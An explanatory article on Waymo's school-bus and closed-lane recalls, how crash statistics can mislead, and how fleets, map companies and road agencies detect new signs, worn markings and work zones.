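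Waymo found the first known school-bus case through its monitoring on 22 September 2025. No police officer had cited the car. Engineers identified the cause in October. The Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 cars after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

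Violations continued. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 in a letter that November, at least five of which happened after Waymo assured the district that it had fixed the software. Those five are fairly weak evidence that the fix failed, because the update took 12 days to reach every car and some of the cars involved may not have had it. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times.

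Waymo may have fixed the cause it found but left others that produce the same behaviour. A car could also pass a stopped bus because a truck hides the stop arm, or because its software wrongly places the bus on the far side of a divided road. Cars could likewise enter closed lanes for more than one reason. To test a fix, testers therefore need to replay the original incidents and also look for the same mistake in situations that don't involve the cause they identified.

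### Quick fixes and a good safety record

After the June recall, Koopman wrote that Waymo had applied quick fixes for problems with school buses, floods and construction zones, kept driving, and then had more incidents with each. He asked why anybody should believe in the next fix. Five months later, Waymo's cars were driving in closed lanes again. Koopman also doubts that any company can track every road hazard in real time, as a restriction based on known closures requires.

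Some of Koopman's other criticisms are less certain. He notes that each recall followed prominent news stories, though he acknowledges that this does not prove the stories caused the recalls. Waymo's own monitoring found the first school-bus case, and in May its committee acted within a day. The evidence better supports a complaint about how long Waymo takes to call a problem a defect, since the recall decisions came three to ten weeks after the incidents that began or renewed each review. Koopman also asks whether the fixes fail because Waymo has moved towards software that learns the whole driving task from examples. Such software may have no separate penalty for an engineer to raise, and retraining it to stay out of one closure could change how it drives elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but Waymo has not published anything that would confirm it.

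Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a company spokesperson calling the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo also described the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. "Isolated" is hard to reconcile with seven cars in one day, but the crash figures could still be correct.

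Closed lanes make up a tiny part of all driving, so even a terrible record there would hardly change the average. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs past a closure, that Waymo's cars have 20 times as many serious crashes as human drivers on those miles, and that they have 95% fewer everywhere else. Their overall rate, relative to human drivers, is

0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 20 ≈ 0.052.

Waymo could still report almost 95% fewer serious crashes. (The share of miles and the factor of 20 are invented.)

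The closed lanes have not yet affected Waymo's average crash rate, because Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, and crash statistics leave out near misses. Eleven incursions without a collision are still compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% per incursion. Waymo's average also comes mostly from city streets, since its freeway service began only in November 2025 and stopped twice in the following year.

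Waymo carries out more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October, so there was one incursion in roughly 260,000 trips. But most of those trips never went near a closed freeway lane. The rate that matters to a construction crew is how often a Waymo that reaches its cones drives through them, and nobody outside the company can calculate that.

Crash totals alone can be misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

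Koopman thinks Waymo's safety claims are overstated and expects that no one will know the net effect of robotaxis on safety for years. In a reply to a reader, he predicts that people will meanwhile compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, because society will demand it. He grants that this isn't the best method if the only goal is to reduce total harm. When a robotaxi enters a closed lane, it is reasonable to compare it with a careful driver, who would never do so.

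The average matters for deciding whether Waymo should operate at all. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, stopping the whole service would probably lead to more injuries, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. The freeway pause may also lead to some injuries, though fewer, because some people will now drive themselves to the airport. But the average doesn't show whether the cars are ready to pass a work zone, where the people at risk are mostly workers who never chose to ride in a Waymo. The DMV's order separated the two decisions by closing the freeways to Waymo and leaving the city streets open.

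## Finding changed signs and markings from fleet data

Waymo began its review in Phoenix only after a car drove into a closed ramp. A fleet can sometimes find a change sooner, because many cars pass the same places with their cameras running. If the first car to pass a new sign reports it, the company can correct its map or software before a later car makes a mistake there.

Some changes, like the commuter's new yield sign, need only a map update, while others, like the first coral sign, also need new training. Companies collect data for both purposes in much the same way.

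### From one report to a corrected map

*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) describes a system designed partly at the carmaker Renault. With a labelling step added, the system would handle the yield sign roughly as follows.

1. A car detects a yield sign where its map has none. In some systems, a driver who brakes where the software would have kept going can also reveal a change.
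2. A rule in the car's software, called a trigger, picks out the disagreement. The car saves a short clip, or only the sign's type and position and the time.
3. The server sends a "job request" to cars that enter the area. Each then uploads what it detects there, even if it found nothing unusual. The server can therefore compare the number of cars that detected the sign with the number that passed it.
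4. The server groups the reports by type of sign and then by position, since satellite positioning can scatter reports of one sign over several metres.
5. People, or a program too slow to run in a car, check what the clips show.
6. The server adds the sign to the map, checks the map's quality and sends it to the cars. If the software had trouble recognising the sign, engineers also add the clips to its training data, retrain it and test it on clips that they kept out of training.

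Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulated steps 3 and 4 with fleets of 5 to 50 cars on a 1.2 km city route with 33 signs. They scored each map from 0 to 1, deducting points for missing signs and for signs that did not exist. The score rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. After roughly 30 journeys, more cars improved only the signs' positions. Grouping by sign type first made a large difference, because several signs often share a post and the server could otherwise merge them.

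The time it takes to collect reports from 30 journeys depends on how busy the road is. In an invented example where one car in a hundred belongs to the fleet, a main road with 10,000 cars a day gets 30 reports in about seven hours. A side street with 200 cars a day needs 15 days, so the commuter could pass her new yield sign ten times before it appeared on the map.

### How Tesla collected unusual stop signs

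Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described the company's method in talks in 2020 and 2021. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company, lists some of the cases he gave that make stop signs harder for software than they seem, including signs that are partly hidden or unusually mounted, signs that do not require the car to stop, and signs that apply only some of the time.

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises how Tesla dealt with signs behind leaves. Engineers noticed that the boxes the software drew around these signs flickered. They trained a detector for partly hidden stop signs on the pictures they already had, then sent it to customers' cars to collect similar pictures. The cars sent back tens of thousands, and Tesla used them to improve the detector. This is Tesla's own account, and the number of pictures does not measure how many hidden signs the cars still missed.

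The first detector did not have to be accurate, because people could discard its mistakes. If only one returned picture in ten showed a hidden stop sign, they could still have thousands of useful examples. But the engineers knew what they were looking for and had some pictures to start with. They might not know about a sign that an agency introduced yesterday, or have any pictures of it.

By 2021 Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running in its cars, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. It also ran new models in "ghost mode", where they made predictions without controlling the car. Human annotators, radar data and large neural networks together supplied the labels. Karpathy called this repeated cycle a "data engine", InsideEVs reports.

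A trigger that responds to the driver's actions is easy to write but imprecise. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) criticises hard-braking searches because they mark a whole scene for one brief event. A hard-braking trigger would also miss a driver who slows gently for a new yield sign. Searches that use only the positions and movements of tracked objects can miss construction signs. *Semantic-Drive* instead uses a model that describes what a scene implies, for example that orange drums are forcing two lanes to merge, which would help to find work zones.

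The labels also determine what the software learns from a clip. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* reports on a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers. The investigation alleges that Tesla told some of them that the software should ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, so that the car would drive more like a person. If that is right, the software would learn to disregard a new no-turn sign even if the fleet photographed it clearly.

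### Maps built from passing cars

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance cameras and chips to many carmakers, builds its maps from data collected by its customers' cars. In its annual report for 2025, the company says it collected 34.5 billion miles of road data that year from an estimated 8 million or more vehicles. Software in each car extracts lanes, signs and other features for the map, and a server combines them automatically.

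The uploads are small, about 10 kilobytes per kilometre according to Mobileye's *Road Experience Management*. An average car in the fleet covered about 4,300 miles in 2025, so it would have uploaded around 70 megabytes that year. This makes it affordable to collect data from millions of cars, but leaves little room for pictures. If a camera mislabels a new sign, the server may have no image to check the label against.

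Mobileye also says it can update its maps in "near-real time". The total mileage does not show how long any particular street goes without an update, since busy roads presumably supply most of the miles.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), who work at Alibaba's Chinese map company Amap, report in *PGU-Decoder* that new software let Amap update its road maps hourly instead of weekly and cut the cost of manual checks by 95%. Manual work on the connections inside a single junction had cost about 25 yuan ($3.50). Amap uses the software in more than 360 cities.

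However, the software starts from road and lane shapes that other systems have produced. It determines how roads connect inside a junction, whether lanes really merge or divide, and on which side of a line a car may drive. "Hourly" therefore describes how often Amap processes updates, not how long a newly painted line takes to appear on a driver's map. A car has to pass the line first, and the driver's device has to download the update. Many factory-fitted navigation systems in Wales still had the old speed limits 20 months after the limits changed.

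Other researchers try to improve the reports before combining them. *CleanMAP* (2025) used a multimodal language model, the same kind of model as LLaVA, to select image sequences in which the model had high confidence. It then merged these with lane shifts and added lanes detected on three stretches of road. Discarding blurred pictures is sensible, but selecting for confidence does not remove every bad report, because sign-reading software can be confident and wrong.

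### Collecting real changes

*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset of real changes to the detailed maps that automated vehicles use. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of recordings from the test cars of Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed. The dataset contains 1,043 recordings from six American cities, with an average length of about 54 seconds. More than 200 show a place where the road no longer matched the car's map. Three panels of reviewers in turn identified, confirmed and described each change.

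The dataset covers lasting changes to lanes and crosswalks. Lambert and Hays left out changed signs. They also left out temporary closures, which they say are far more common in cities. They argued that a car should detect cones and signs as objects instead of relying on a comparison with the map. The new line at the commuter's junction might have counted as a change, but the yield sign would not have.

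To estimate how often roads change, researchers divided each city into squares 30 metres across. Test cars encountered a changed lane or crosswalk once in every 18,124 times they entered a square. If each entry represents 30 metres of driving, that is about once every 540 km. The rate varied greatly between cities. Among squares visited at least five times, 0.68% changed within five months in Pittsburgh, compared with 0.07% in Palo Alto. A company that tested its map updates only in Palo Alto could badly underestimate the work needed in Pittsburgh.

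Real changes were too rare to train on, so Lambert and Hays made artificial ones by editing correct maps, for example by deleting crosswalks, adding bike lanes or altering lines. They trained programs to judge whether a map matched the camera image. The most accurate program scored 84% on artificial changes and 73% on real ones, where guessing would score 50%. On the real data, it flagged 72% of the changed scenes and accepted 74% of the unchanged ones.

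A program that received only the map, with no picture of the road, also scored 84% on artificial changes but only 54% on real ones. It had learned to detect edited maps, for instance from an asymmetrical layout of crosswalks, which revealed almost nothing about the actual road. A developer who tested only on edited maps would have thought the two programs equally good.

Progress since then looks modest in public tests. In 2025, *RTMap*, developed by Alibaba's delivery company Cainiao and Beijing Normal University, was tested on real crosswalk changes from the same dataset. It correctly classified 48.9% of the changed scenes and 66.0% of the unchanged ones, an average of 57.4%, compared with 54.1% for the older method. These scores cover only crosswalks, so they are not directly comparable with the 73%. A system that misses about half of the changed crosswalks cannot keep a map current from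 single passes.

Repeated passes did help *RTMap* draw the map. On straight roads, its average precision rose from 45.6% on the second pass to 57.6% on the third. But it did not yet have a way to distinguish a lasting change from something that briefly blocks the view. *RTMap* predicts that repeated passes will gradually filter out temporary observations. That should work for a parked truck, but a one-night lane closure could end before enough cars had passed to confirm it.

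*SceneEdited*, the 2025 benchmark for updating three-dimensional maps, also relies on artificial changes. Another problem it raises is that a program comparing images may find the general area of a change without locating it precisely enough to correct the map. Companies may have better unpublished detectors, but outsiders cannot check them without a newer collection of real changes.

### Why most alarms are false

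Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms, because nearly every sign it passes is an old one. Suppose that 1 sign in 10,000 is new, and that a detector flags 95% of new signs and 5% of old ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

(r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f),

where r is the share of signs that are new (0.0001), d is the detection rate (0.95) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.05). The answer is about 0.2%. Out of a million signs, 100 are new and the detector flags 95 of them, along with 49,995 old ones.

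The program that Lambert and Hays trained would do worse. If its results held for every 30-metre square, it would raise about 4,700 false alarms for each changed square a vehicle entered and miss more than a quarter of the changes.

A company can reduce the false alarms by waiting until several cars agree. Suppose it requires alarms from at least three of five passes. If the passes are independent, the chance that an old sign meets this requirement is

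10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵ ≈ 0.00116.

The same formula with d in place of f gives 0.9988 for a new sign. False alarms fall to 1,158, nearly all new signs still trigger an alarm, and about 8% of the alarms are real.

Stricter rules look better still, as the fourth column of this table shows. The last column drops the assumption of independence. It supposes that 1% of old signs fool every car, while the other false alarms occur at random and the total for a single pass stays at 5%. (All these rates are invented.)

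| Passes that must raise an alarm | New signs found (of 100) | False alarms, independent passes | Real alarms, independent passes | Real alarms, if 1% of old signs fool every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9 | 1,158 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7 | 30 | 77% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4 | 0.3 | 99.6% | 0.8% |

If errors are independent between passes, the company could require alarms on four of the five passes and send somebody to check each sign flagged. But if 1% of old signs set off a false alarm in every car, about 10,000 false alarms remain however many passes it requires, and requiring all five mainly makes the company miss more new signs.

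Cars with the same software are much closer to the last column. They have the same cameras at the same height and learned from the same pictures. If one car reports a bent yield sign as new, the next probably will too, just as seven Waymo cars drove into closed Bay Area lanes on one day. Five reports from such cars may therefore be little better evidence than one.

The Renault simulation does not include this problem. Its cars miss signs at random, with a 10% chance each time, so another car soon finds a sign that one car misses. On a real street, a branch can hide the sign from all 30 cars. The simulation also chooses wrong labels at random, so they rarely agree. Real cars that share a closed-set classifier are likely to give an unfamiliar sign the same wrong label, and the server would count their agreement as confirmation. Thirty journeys is therefore probably an optimistic estimate.

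Varying the evidence would help more than adding passes. A company could require reports from cars with different cameras or software, from both directions, or from different times of day. Open-set scores can help rank the reports, but cars with the same software share the errors in those scores too.

People can also deal with the persistent false alarms without much work. Checking 10,000 clips at one minute each takes about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. Once someone confirms that the bent sign is old, the system can stop reporting it until its appearance changes again. If people had to check 49,995 alarms per million signs after every pass, the work would never end.

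### New signs that set off no alarm

None of these rules helps with a new sign that every car misses. The map shows no sign and the cameras detect none, so there is no mismatch between them. The server may even receive hundreds of reports that appear to confirm the old map.

A removed sign is easier to detect than a new one because the software can use the map to find where the sign should be. But a truck in front of a stop sign can make it look as if the sign has been removed. Lambert and Hays had this problem with crosswalks, so they used lidar to work out which mapped areas were hidden behind other objects. This kept the program from mistaking a hidden crosswalk for a deleted one.

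A driver could reveal a sign that the software has missed, but only by reacting to it. When Martens and Fox changed a priority junction in their simulator, ten of the twelve drivers showed no response. If regular drivers do the same at the commuter's junction, the records will show cars passing through at their usual speed. Drivers who are new to the road may be more useful because they have not learned to expect priority. A company could give more weight to unexplained braking by people who have rarely driven there. Driverless cars cannot provide this evidence because they have no driver whose reaction could differ from the software's.

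To find out how many new signs its fleet misses, a company needs information beyond the fleet's own reports. If 1 sign in 10,000 is new, a reviewer checking random clips would have to look at about 10,000 signs to find one, and many more to estimate the miss rate. Getting a list of recently installed signs from a road agency and counting how many the fleet had reported would be far quicker. If an agency installed 200 signs and the fleet found 150, the fleet missed a quarter of them.

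### Worn markings and damaged signs

Road agencies know where they have put up new signs, but not always which old ones have faded or fallen over. Cars with lane-keeping cameras pass most of the agencies' markings every day. Reports of late warnings from these cars, like those at worn dashes in the Indiana tests, could lead agencies to send a crew before the next scheduled inspection.

Agencies would still need instruments that measure how much light a marking reflects, because a car's camera may lose a line in rain, in low sun or against pale concrete even if the paint is sound. Repeated reports of a lost line on dry nights would be better evidence of worn reflective beads. Cars with the same camera may still all miss a marking that drivers can see well, but an agency that wants its markings to work for these systems would have reason to know about those failures too.

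To adapt a program that detects map changes for road maintenance, an agency would need to label the same pictures differently. Lambert and Hays wanted their program to ignore faded markings, since fading does not alter the layout of the lanes, but a maintenance crew needs to find those markings.

A lack of suitable training pictures also makes it harder to detect changes in signs. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) finds that no existing collection of sign pictures with condition labels lets researchers follow a sign's condition over time. Many of the pictures are close-ups of the sign's face that leave out the post. Software can learn to recognize graffiti from them, but not to tell whether a leaning post was upright last month.

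### The Work Zone Data Exchange

Work zones change too quickly for a map that is updated only after 30 journeys, so the agency or contractor that closes a lane is usually the best source of information about it. U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026) cites an estimated 113,000 U.S. work-zone crashes in 2024, in which 850 people died.

Many agencies already kept records of their work zones, but in different formats, which made them expensive for carmakers and navigation companies to use. The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common format for publishing these records. According to U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, the department started it to encourage voluntary adoption and aims to get the data into vehicles for both human drivers and automated driving systems. In 2021 the department gave 13 states about $2.4 million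 in total to set up feeds.

By June 2026 the national registry had 40 active feeds. U.S. DOT's *Connected Corridors* puts the number of states publishing standardised data at 35. The registry's count can be higher because counties, toll roads and the National Park Service also publish feeds. Neither number measures how many of a state's work zones appear in its feed. Local roads are a particular gap. *Extending the Wisconsin Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) to Local Roads*, by Schwark, Collins and colleagues, describes a project to fill that gap in Wisconsin with data from devices at the site.

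The format is also changing. Version 4.0 was incompatible with earlier versions, and in 2025 the Institute of Transportation Engineers published a formal successor called Connected Work Zones. Colorado switched first, and Massachusetts and Illinois have since published feeds in the new format. For now, a company that wants national coverage has to read both the old and new formats.

The counts of feeds and states also don't show how soon a feed is updated after a crew moves its cones. The Volpe Center runs a dashboard that checks feeds for systemic errors and for entries that break the format, but a correctly formatted entry can still have the wrong time. In a hypothetical case, an entry lists a 9 p.m. start for a closure that began at 8:30. If a robotaxi passed every three minutes, ten would reach the cones before the listed start. U.S. DOT names scattered sources and the lack of shared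 quality standards among the obstacles to accurate, current information.

Equipment at the site can shorten the delay. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) describes "smart" work-zone devices that help identify whether, when, and exactly where a work zone is operating. Combining their signals with the planned schedule makes a feed more accurate. A device on the first piece of equipment that closes the lane could report the closure at 8:30, even if the schedule listed a different time. Passing cars could also report the cones, which would help when crews have no such devices.

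The department's list of feeds includes Maricopa County, where Phoenix is, and the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, which covers the San Francisco Bay Area. Some standardised data therefore existed for both regions where Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, but the feeds may not have included those closures, and Waymo's cars may not have used the feeds.

### Who can see the data

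Work-zone feeds are public, but companies usually keep the data their cars record to themselves. If Mobileye's cars detect a new yield sign, Tesla's cars do not receive that information, and the county may not find out that half of the cars missed the sign.

Clips are more sensitive than map data because they can show faces, number plates and people's homes, and workers have to watch them to label them. Mobileye says the data it uploads for its maps is fully anonymised. Removing a driver's name may not be enough if the positions can be joined into trips, since a car that leaves the same driveway every morning is easy to connect with a household. A company can reduce this risk by sending short, separate stretches of road and dropping the start and end of each trip, but it then learns less about residential streets, where fleet cars already drive least often.
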